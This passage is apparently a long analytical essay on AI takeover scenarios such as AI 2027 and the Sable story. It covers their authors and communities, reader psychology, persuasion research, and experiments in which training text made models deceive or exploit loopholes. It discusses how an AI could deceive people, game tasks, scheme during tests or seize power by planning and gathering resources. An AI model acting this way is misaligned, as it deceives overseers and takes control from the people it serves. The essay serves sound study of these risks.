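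*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by a commenter posting as S.K., answers Mechanize's essay almost paragraph by paragraph. It summarizes the book's claims chapter by chapter without the parables, and calls the metaphors an unfortunate habit that makes the argument look worse than it is. Its strongest point is that no current AI could survive without people, so even one with alien goals would gain nothing by rebelling now. We would expect peaceful chatbots whether AI is safe or merely weak, so their good behavior can't settle the question for either side.

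In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argues that *AI 2027* is fan fiction in disguise. Fan fiction writers borrow a world their readers already know, so they don't have to build one. Bender thinks *AI 2027* borrows its world from Bostrom and others with similar views, but presents it as original and as non-fiction to influence policymakers. She doesn't object to fan fiction itself, only to presenting it as something else.

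Her point about borrowing is fair, because these stories share many plot beats and several of their writers know one another. But a borrowed idea can still be correct. The charge of disguise is weaker, since *AI 2027* is labeled a scenario and includes forecasts that people can check. Nearly a million people visited its website within a few weeks, so it also reached far beyond the small circle of fans who would already know its world.

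Marcus likes the aim of *AI 2027*, which he takes to be frightening people into action, but thinks it speeds up the race its authors want to slow down. He argues that the scenario makes superintelligence seem imminent, which helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, and that its plot about rivalry between the US and China encourages hawks in both countries to spend more. He would prefer an international research effort on AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

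The best reply is that the companies were already telling investors that powerful AI was close, and if their critics kept quiet, the public would hear only the optimistic version. The race also kills everyone in the ending that Marcus discusses, which gives readers a reason to oppose racing. He complains that the team never considers working with China, but diplomats discuss a treaty in the other ending, and *AI 2040* recommends one. Still, readers may miss the intended lesson. An official could easily remember that China was two months behind and forget how the story ended. Marcus cites no investment or budget that the scenario increased, so his claim remains a reasonable suspicion.

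Marcus has evidence that a story that predicts a date can damage its authors' credibility. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when Kokotajlo moved his forecast back, according to Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus concluded that AI able to match people at everything wasn't coming in 2027. In November 2026, however, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward again and said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

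### When would selection be dishonest?

Choosing an example to suit the audience is a normal part of teaching. A doctor who warns a patient about heart attacks rather than a rarer result of smoking hasn't misled anyone. The choice becomes misreporting when authors state or imply that something is more likely than they believe it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid misreporting what they expect, because they tell readers which parts of the story they chose for convenience. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, however, calls the ending "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible." They would therefore be misreporting if they privately expected most people to survive, but not if they privately expected Sable to take a different route.

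Private forecasts, drafts or messages that contradict an author's public claims would be the clearest evidence of misreporting. A campaigner who told one political party that extinction was likely and another that it was remote would also be misreporting to at least one of them. García Martínez warns against this, partly because lawmakers compare what they are told. Her account of her own honesty isn't proof, but others who attended the briefings could check it.

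Bets offer another test, because people who exaggerate should be reluctant to risk money at the odds they announce. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, its team bet $100 at even odds that AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The team also made a bet with Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who pays $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and receives $100 if it doesn't. The second bet is weak evidence of the team's confidence, because anyone who put the chance above one in nine would expect to profit from it. The first is better evidence, although the stake is small.

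The title *AI 2027* is a borderline case. The team had said several times that its median date was later than its most likely one, but a title has room for only one date. Readers who took 2027 for the median would have been misled, though the team never claimed it was.

Honest authors can together give the public a distorted picture. Suppose ten campaigners each believe that an escape, a war between AIs and a slow economic takeover are equally likely. All ten talk about the escape, because the story is short and they can cite an experiment. Their audiences hear about the escape ten times and never hear about the other two dangers. The campaigners could correct this by saying how likely they think the escape is compared with the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares partly do this in their resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they warn that any particular path becomes very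 unlikely after only a few plot choices.

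## Who writes the scenarios, and does it matter?

If ten campaigners all describe an AI escaping, each may have thought of it independently, or they may all have got it from the same book. So few people write takeover scenarios that we can look for such connections. The table covers eight of the best-known scenarios and relies on what their authors publish about themselves.

| Scenario | Written by | Work at the time | Based mainly in |
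|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, head of an institute at Oxford | Britain |
| *What failure looks like* | Paul Christiano | Safety researcher at OpenAI | United States |
| Production Web | Andrew Critch | Researcher at the University of California, Berkeley | United States |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Gwern Branwen (a pseudonym) | Independent writer | United States |
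| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Jan Kulveit and five others | University and nonprofit researchers | Several countries, including the Czech Republic and Canada |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* | Joshua Clymer | Researcher at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit | United States |
| *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo and four others | Forecasters, a student and a blogger | United States |
| Sable story | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Founder and president of MIRI | United States |

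Most of these people research AI safety for a living. None is an economist, a military officer or a professional novelist, although their plots depend on how markets, armies and governments behave.

The author notes for *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted, list the team's credentials. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and had published earlier forecasts. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at MIRI. Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard.

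Several of these writers' careers overlap. Critch also did research at MIRI, and Kulveit worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 forecast for a workshop connected with the AI Vignettes Project.

The *AI 2027* notes contain nothing about who paid for the work. MIRI has announced its largest gifts, including $7.7 million in 2020 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has supported much of the field. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who later criticized *AI 2027*, gave MIRI about $4.4 million in cryptocurrency, which helped to pay the people who wrote another scenario.

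### The communities around the authors

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Many of them read and write for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The two communities overlap, and both ran surveys in 2024.

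| | Effective altruism | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Average age | 32 | 32 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| White | 75% | 78% (non-Hispanic) |
| Living in the United States | 34% | 49% |
| Living in the United Kingdom | 14% | 7% |
| Education | Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25 | About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree |

More than half of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in computing. The EA community is less American than the listed scenario authors. In *EA Survey 2024*, 32% of respondents came from European countries other than the UK and 20% from the rest of the world.

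These figures are only a rough guide. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare the sample with, and the organizers suspect that less committed people are less likely to answer. The LessWrong census had half as many respondents as the year before, after its organizer promoted it less, and about half of them had taken an earlier census. Both surveys also describe the authors' communities rather than the authors themselves.

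About 22% of respondents to the LessWrong census found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky, and 17% through Alexander's blogs. Nearly four in ten therefore found it through a writer who later worked on *AI 2027* or the Sable story. Alexander also started the census, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*.

### How a small network could narrow the stories

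Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums about AI and humanity's future, and decides to make a career of reducing the risk from AI. She then builds language models at a technology company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums in her spare time. Eventually, she notices that the people who shaped her own choices are also influencing industry, universities and governments.

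Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They show how a belief could spread from one to another. A common culture doesn't show that a field is wrong, since economics students also share textbooks, conferences and employers, but it suggests several ways in which people in a network could come to write more similar stories.

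Shared reading gives writers the same starting point. A student who meets the subject through *Superintelligence* learns to ask what one very capable AI would do, and may not think to ask about a million mediocre ones. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a self-critical EA Forum post, raises the concern that some newcomers accept that AI is dangerous without fully understanding why or having faced strong counterarguments.

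Reviewers who share an assumption may all miss the same mistake. If 100 reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of noticing a flaw in a scenario, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But if the flaw follows from an assumption they all share, adding more reviewers helps little. Over 100 people commented on *AI 2027*, and how good a check this was depends on how differently they think.

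The same problem affects realism checks such as the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*. Players decide what a government or company would plausibly do next, and a move they all find silly will probably not reach the final draft. A union organizer at the table might have called a general strike, and a retired civil servant might have known how long a ministry takes to buy software.

Shared funders can influence which projects exist. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, put large sums into effective altruism and related causes in 2022, the year the exchange went bankrupt. A funder can influence plots without asking for a particular one, just by preferring applicants whose worries it already understands. On the other hand, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that a shortage of talent, not money, now holds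 the field back. If so, a good writer with an unusual scenario should have a better chance of a grant than before.

Insiders have made some of these complaints too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects interviews from 2023 and early 2024 that encouraged AI safety experts to give their own views instead of deferring to other people's. Asked about the community's mistakes, some said it was too insular or did too little independent thinking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes part of the problem to the field's decision to build its own institutions outside universities, which let it avoid academia's drawbacks but perhaps also miss out on some of its strengths. About 83% of collaborations on papers stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms.

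### Who studies existential risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader criticism of research on existential risk. They were insiders too, since Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines the views that we should maximize total well-being, that technology should transform human beings, and that the far future matters enormously.

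In the 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp object that this school defines existential risk as the loss of a very large amount of value rather than as human extinction. They argue that most people don't hold the values behind this definition, so a small group is making judgments for all humanity. They also think the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

Their criticism may help explain the endings of takeover stories, though it isn't specifically about them. If the main question is whether humanity achieves a vast and flourishing future, then a comfortable world that never gets there counts as a failure, like extinction. An author who thinks this way has less reason to explore the difference between being dead and being permanently unimportant. This is only a possible influence, since *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from the same field and is mostly about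 such a middle state.

The reaction to the paper is better evidence about funders. In an accompanying forum post, Cremer described losing friends and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, and fears that funders would turn against the two of them and their institutes. This is one side's account, but it shows how shared funding can discourage criticism even if no funder makes a threat.

### Do technologists see their own companies in AI?

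The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested another way that authors' surroundings could affect their stories. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth single-mindedly and ignoring the damage. He concluded that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine a superintelligence, they imagine unrestrained capitalism. In his view, both the imagined AI and the companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense.

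The comparison fits Sable well, since it acquires resources, undermines competitors and treats people as a means to an end. But it fits Critch's Production Web better, because the dangerous systems there are companies. If writers mostly projected corporate behavior onto AI, we might expect more stories about competing automated firms and fewer about a single AI scheming in secret.

Companies and AIs could also resemble each other without any projection, because money and influence are useful for almost any goal, and companies, political parties and machines would all tend to collect them. Chiang offered an interpretation and did not compare what technologists imagine with what other people imagine. The worry is also older than Silicon Valley's giants. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient,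 the catastrophe of their dominance was coming "nearer and nearer". Alan Turing had already said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### What an author's background can tell us

Even if every scenario author came from Berkeley, their scenarios could be right. The same reasoning applies to their critics. Ahmed and colleagues published their article in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. The article's appearance in that issue is not a reason to reject it.

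How authors came to a plot affects how much we should learn from their agreement on it. Suppose each author who independently arrives at a plot doubles the odds that it is realistic. Ten independent authors would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them got the plot from the tenth, all ten would only double the odds. The real authors have overlapping careers and shared reading, so they fall somewhere between these extremes, probably far from full independence.

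A second reply is that expertise is concentrated. A handful of companies build the most capable AI, many of them around San Francisco, and outsiders can't study a model before its release. A forecaster who knows how these companies train their systems will probably have worked for one or know people who do. This is a good reason to trust the network on what the next models will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust it on how a parliament, an army or a labor union would respond, which makes up much of every takeover story.

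Members of the network also disagree sharply with one another. The main alternatives to the lone, scheming AI came from Christiano, Critch and Kulveit, who belong to the same network as Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 did not collectively favor any of the named scenarios. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They were good at predicting how promising their colleagues would find various lines of research, but they didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment.

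Still, these authors disagree mostly about the route to takeover, since nearly all of them write about agentic, general AIs. If the network has narrowed the stories, it has probably done so through premises like this one, which its members seldom need to defend to each other. In Field's broader sample of AI experts, more than a third expected AI to remain a tool.

Demographic background seems to matter less than involvement in the effective altruism (EA) community. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that demographics played a limited role in how EA respondents ranked causes. Engagement with EA was by far the strongest predictor, and highly engaged people gave AI risk a higher priority. They may have learned this from the community, or they may have become more involved because they were already worried. Either way, recruiting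 more varied writers might not produce more varied stories if they all joined the same forums first.

### Language models as authors

Anyone can now ask a language model for a takeover scenario, so scenarios no longer have to come from a small circle of human authors. But three studies suggest that using language models could make stories more alike.

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people are losing touch with their traditions, and brings the community together, often with a festival. Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and one Ghanaian story had young people absorbed in their smartphones, but a festival saved that village too. The study used a single small model and a very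 short prompt, so it shows what that model writes when given almost no instructions.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested ten models on 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. Each model wrote two stories per prompt, and the human stories, of 200 to 300 words, came from the same forum. A judge then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

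When the first story came from a model, human judges chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time. This comparison is fairer than one between two stories by the same model, since any author may repeat themselves. The human judges saw only 100 sets of stories, so D K and Hatzel used automated methods for the larger comparisons. The method they used to compare all ten models agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. It matched a model's story with a human one in only 9% to 17% of cases. When the first story was human, it chose another human story over a model's just 31% of the time. A typical model story was apparently closer to each human story than the human stories were to one another.

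In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in longer fiction. They turned 10,272 published short stories into writing prompts, had five models write a story of several thousand words for each prompt, and compared all 61,608 stories, human and AI, on 304 features. The models' stories clustered together. They tended to explain their themes too much and follow one tidy plot line, whereas human authors wrote more morally ambiguous choices and jumped around more in time. The best-known takeover stories also follow a single tidy plot line, unlike structural scenarios.

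None of these studies tested takeover scenarios. The village festivals show that the ending a model writes most often can be reconciliation rather than extinction, so we can't assume that models would exaggerate the doom in human stories. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested and may write differently. But models learn from published text, which includes takeover stories, so a real model could pick up a plot from Branwen's story, much as Clippy picks up its role in that story from an old web page.

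Just asking a model for an original story may not help much. D K and Hatzel showed each model the earlier stories and told it to write one as different from them as possible, yet the models' stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human ones. A more promising approach is to choose the unusual features in advance, such as a narrow AI, many owners and a partial recovery, and ask the model to fit them together.

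## What do vivid scenarios do to their readers?

Every detail an author adds to a takeover scenario makes it less likely, because one more thing has to happen. "An AI escapes and causes a pandemic" can't be more likely than "an AI escapes". Yet readers often find the longer version easier to believe. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy* when people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

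In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported questioning 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then completely suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the second scenario cannot be more likely than the first because it includes the same suspension of relations.

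The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if the invasion happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate for both events together. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which the forecasters rated at 0.36% with a sharp rise in prices and 0.22% when no price rise was mentioned. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. If so, a scenario should be most persuasive when it supplies a cause that readers wouldn't have thought of themselves.

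The links between details matter too. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age described a different, unrelated man. In a takeover scenario, almost all the events are linked by cause and effect.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favor outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. Readers of the Sable story watch one plan work and don't see the hundreds of small accidents that could have ruined it. But a takeover can also happen in many ways, most of them unlikely on their own. The same reader might therefore overestimate the chance of Sable's route and underestimate the total risk of takeover.

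The wording of a question affects how often people judge a detailed description more likely than one of its parts. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compares results from a classic problem about a dull man named Bill and from similar problems. When people ranked statements by likelihood, 87% put "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" above "Bill plays jazz for a hobby". When people estimated how many of 100 such people would fit each description, 22% made this kind of mistake. Readers of *AI 2027* could likewise estimate in how many of 100 futures the whole story happens, and in how many the ending happens by any route.

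Asking people to estimate frequencies doesn't always prevent the conjunction fallacy. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated two problems that test for it with 1,032 people. When people estimated frequencies, the fallacy still appeared in one problem but not in the other, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, a record of replications.

### What imagining an event does

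Simply imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it had no additional effect.

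*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) describes some studies that followed Carroll's. People who imagined being arrested came to think it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe. In the paper's own experiment, students imagined catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as muscle aches, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

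Structural scenarios could be at a disadvantage here. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the world they describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* is hard to picture, so readers who try and fail may come away less worried than before. An escaping AI is easier to picture, so imagining one may increase their worry.

Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) offers another reason for the effect. When people imagine a possibility, as they do when they read fiction properly, they temporarily treat it as true and check how well it fits what they know. While they do so, they stop looking for alternatives.

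But imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, divided 187 students into four groups, one of which repeatedly imagined achieving their own goals. Those students didn't come to see success as more likely than students who had searched for rotated letters did. Imagining may change people's expectations less on subjects they have already thought about a lot.

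### Authors are readers too

Scenario authors spend months picturing their story, while Carroll's students spent minutes. Training in forecasting does not guarantee protection, since many of the forecasters in Istanbul used scenarios at work. Writing one period at a time, as the *AI 2027* team did, may add to the problem, because each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate an outcome's likelihood when they make such conditional predictions, because seeing the condition and outcome together makes the connection look stronger.

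Authors also have an advantage over their readers, because they know what they left out. In an experiment in Koehler and Harvey's *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (1997), some people guessed countries from their outlines and a few facts, and others judged those answers. The guessers were 38% confident on average and the observers 50%, but only 32% of the answers were right. Koehler and Harvey think that people who come up with an answer also come up with alternatives, which keep them cautious. After its discarded drafts and tabletop exercises, the *AI 2027* team probably had more alternatives in mind than someone who read only the finished text.

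In a task where people tried to steer an outcome into a target range, the pattern reversed, and the people steering were more confident than the observers. An author who steers a story toward a chosen ending, as in *AI 2040*, may therefore have more reason to distrust their confidence than one who writes forwards.

### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus suspected that readers of *AI 2027* were making the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described. To show how unlikely the story was, he imagined that it depended on eight developments, such as AI systems becoming reliable. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. If the eight are independent, the chance that all happen is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concluded that the chance of the scenario's ending coming true within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

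Marcus is right that adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, and this doesn't depend on his pessimistic numbers. Even if eight independent steps each had a 90% chance, all eight would happen only 43% of the time.

Marcus assumed "for simplicity" that the steps were independent. But in *AI 2027*, each AI helps build the next, so an early success makes later ones more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the eight steps has a 50% chance, and if it isn't, none of them can happen. Each step still has a 5% chance overall, as Marcus supposed, but the chance of all eight is 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or about 1 in 2,560, which is ten million times higher than his figure.

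That is the chance of one story, and other stories could also end in takeover. If there were a hundred such stories, all equally likely, and at most one could come true, the chance of a takeover would be about 4%. So someone could be almost certain that *AI 2027* won't happen as written and still consider takeover a serious danger.

In his multiplication, Marcus also counts a late step as a failed one. Yet he points out that if one development arrives late, the rest of the timeline moves back, which is a reason to expect takeover later rather than never. His number therefore bears mainly on the schedule and the particular ending, and tells us little about whether AI will ever take control. He also writes that he can't promise AI with general intelligence won't arrive within ten years.

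In 2025, Marcus saw only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and he expected such agents to remain demos in need of debugging for years. By October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn had reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. Marcus may have been right about the end of 2025, but the years of debugging he expected didn't happen.

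If the steps are independent and one comes true, the chance of the remaining seven is about 1 in 1.3 billion. In the example with linked steps, a single success would show that AI research is easy to automate, and the chance of the other seven would rise to 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

### The likeliest story and the middle of the forecast

Readers can also mistake the date in a story for the forecast date. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one MIRI researcher's personal view, separates the two. In the likeliest single story, people lose control at the end of 2027, but the median date, with even odds of earlier or later, is probably around 2030 or 2031. The median is later because a single storyline leaves out individually unlikely shocks, which can delay AI more than they can speed it up, as the AI Futures Project also noted. People who plan building projects step by step miss their deadlines for the same reason.

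For example, a forecaster might give an 18% chance of takeover in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and leave the other 50% for later or never. The most likely year, 2027, would be a fair choice for a scenario, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that takeover won't happen then. The MIRI researcher also predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast.

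### Do stories change what people think and do?

Most research on persuasive stories isn't about AI. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and audio drama, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved people's beliefs toward the story's message by about 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 62% of those who hadn't seen or heard it. The effects were about as large after a delay as they were immediately after the story.

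Fourteen experiments compared a story with a factual message that had equivalent content, and the difference in their effects wasn't statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a story's main advantage may be that it reaches more people. If that is right, a vivid scenario and a dry report would affect a given reader about equally, but far fewer people would finish the report.

Most takeover scenarios are text, which may make them less persuasive. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Fear of a danger may be easier to change than other attitudes. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories significantly increased people's sense of environmental risk, especially on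 video.

The best evidence about AI itself comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. Because Hoes and Gilardi controlled who saw which headlines, they could show that the headlines caused the change. But a headline is much shorter than *AI 2027*, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas projects compete for a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stories could still divert funding and regulators' attention.

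Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy, so they have a practical reason to find out what works, but also a stake in the answer.

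### Politicians and markets

Effects are harder to identify outside an experiment, because nobody knows what a reader would have done without the story. Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. In the same interview, he worried that if the United States paused AI development, China might not. He had already warned against excessive caution about AI in a speech in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, so his worry may not have come from the scenario, even though fear of China decides the committee's vote in it. For the same reason, it is hard to test Marcus's charge that such scenarios feed the race.

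According to Gizmodo, *Europe 2031* has informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. This is closer to evidence of influence than somebody merely having read it, though a story can inform talks without changing their outcome.

An older case shows what a lasting effect might look like. Montgomery and Nelson warn in *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020) that policymakers can fixate on one vivid AI scenario and neglect duller ones. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Kanwisher argued that these scenarios led planners to put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. But the scenarios may not have caused the alert, since fear of a surprise attack could have produced both.

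Gizmodo also says that "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 2026 scenario by Citrini Research, "caused stocks to dip". The scenario is about mass unemployment among office workers rather than an AI takeover, but it shows how quickly people might react to fiction about AI. A fall in prices after publication doesn't prove that the story caused it, since markets respond to many things at once. The evidence would be better if, within hours of publication, shares in companies in the story fell further than shares in similar companies outside it. Even then, some traders may have sold because they expected other people to believe the story, not because they believed it themselves.

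### AI systems trained on the stories

Developers train language models on collections of text that include takeover stories and arguments about them. In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested that this could produce *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A model that has learned to predict text in which AIs deceive people may deceive people too when its developers tell it that it is an AI.

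The idea requires a model to turn descriptions into behavior, which experiments show can happen. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of its answers. A model could then answer in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to Turner's worry by training models on invented documents claiming that Claude often exploits loopholes to score well on tasks. The models then exploited loopholes more often, though ordinary further training removed the most serious cases.

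The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied the training text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

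Tice and colleagues controlled the training text, so they have good evidence that such text can cause misaligned behavior. They didn't measure the effect of the Sable story or *AI 2027*, which make up a tiny share of any large model's training data. If a commercial model schemes during a safety test, takeover fiction is only one possible cause. Its training might have rewarded scheming, or the test might read so much like a thriller that the model continues the plot.

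In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the remedy on older Claude models. Training on stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehavior, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score but not its behavior in separate audits.

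These results don't show that bad stories caused the original misbehavior, since a remedy can work without removing the cause. But they do give writers a reason to add to the few stories in which a capable AI has a chance to seize power and decides against it, whether or not that scenario is likely. These stories don't have to be exciting, because a developer can use them for training without publishing them.

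## Are the unwritten combinations simply implausible?

A government deciding what to prepare for has to ask whether the events in a story could happen, whereas a developer can train an AI on stories about machines that turn down power even if such machines are unlikely. If the unwritten combinations are close to impossible, writers were right to leave them out, and the familiar plot may be common because it is roughly what would happen.

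### Features that go together

The features of a takeover depend on one another, so the 32 combinations counted earlier are not equally likely. Suppose half of all takeovers begin with a sudden jump in ability, and a single AI wins in 90% of those but in only 20% of the gradual ones. A sudden takeover by many AIs then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, instead of the 25% it would have if all the combinations were equally likely. Seven stories drawn at random with these probabilities would have about a 70% chance of including no sudden takeover by many AIs. Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios include one, Critch's flash economy, which is possible only if the breakthrough leaks or somebody shares it before one company can monopolize it.

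A faster takeoff favors a single winner only to the extent that AI speeds up research more than it speeds up copying. If AI doubles in capability every year, a company that is three months ahead has an AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If AI doubles in capability every month, the same lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable. But fast AI could also help rivals catch up. If research and copying both sped up twelvefold, the three-month lead would shrink to about a week, and the leader's AI would again be only about 1.2 times as capable.

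Some features can also make up for others. An AI that starts with nothing and has alert opponents must be extraordinarily capable to win. One that already runs factories and drones can win with much less capability, but then the writer has to explain why people spent years handing them over. Nobody writes about a weak AI that slowly takes over a careful society, with good reason, since nothing in that story would make the takeover happen.

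The ability to plan matters too. In an essay written after his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith lists what an AI needs before it will seize power in the usual way. It has to make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough to carry them out, and notice that going rogue is an option. It also has to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to steal computing power, even if the extra power might help.

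These conditions explain why hardly anyone writes about an AI that seizes power without being able to plan, but they don't rule out an AI that is given power by people. An AI without plans of its own could not defend its position against a determined challenge, but in a structural scenario nobody manages to mount such a challenge.

### Why many goals lead to power

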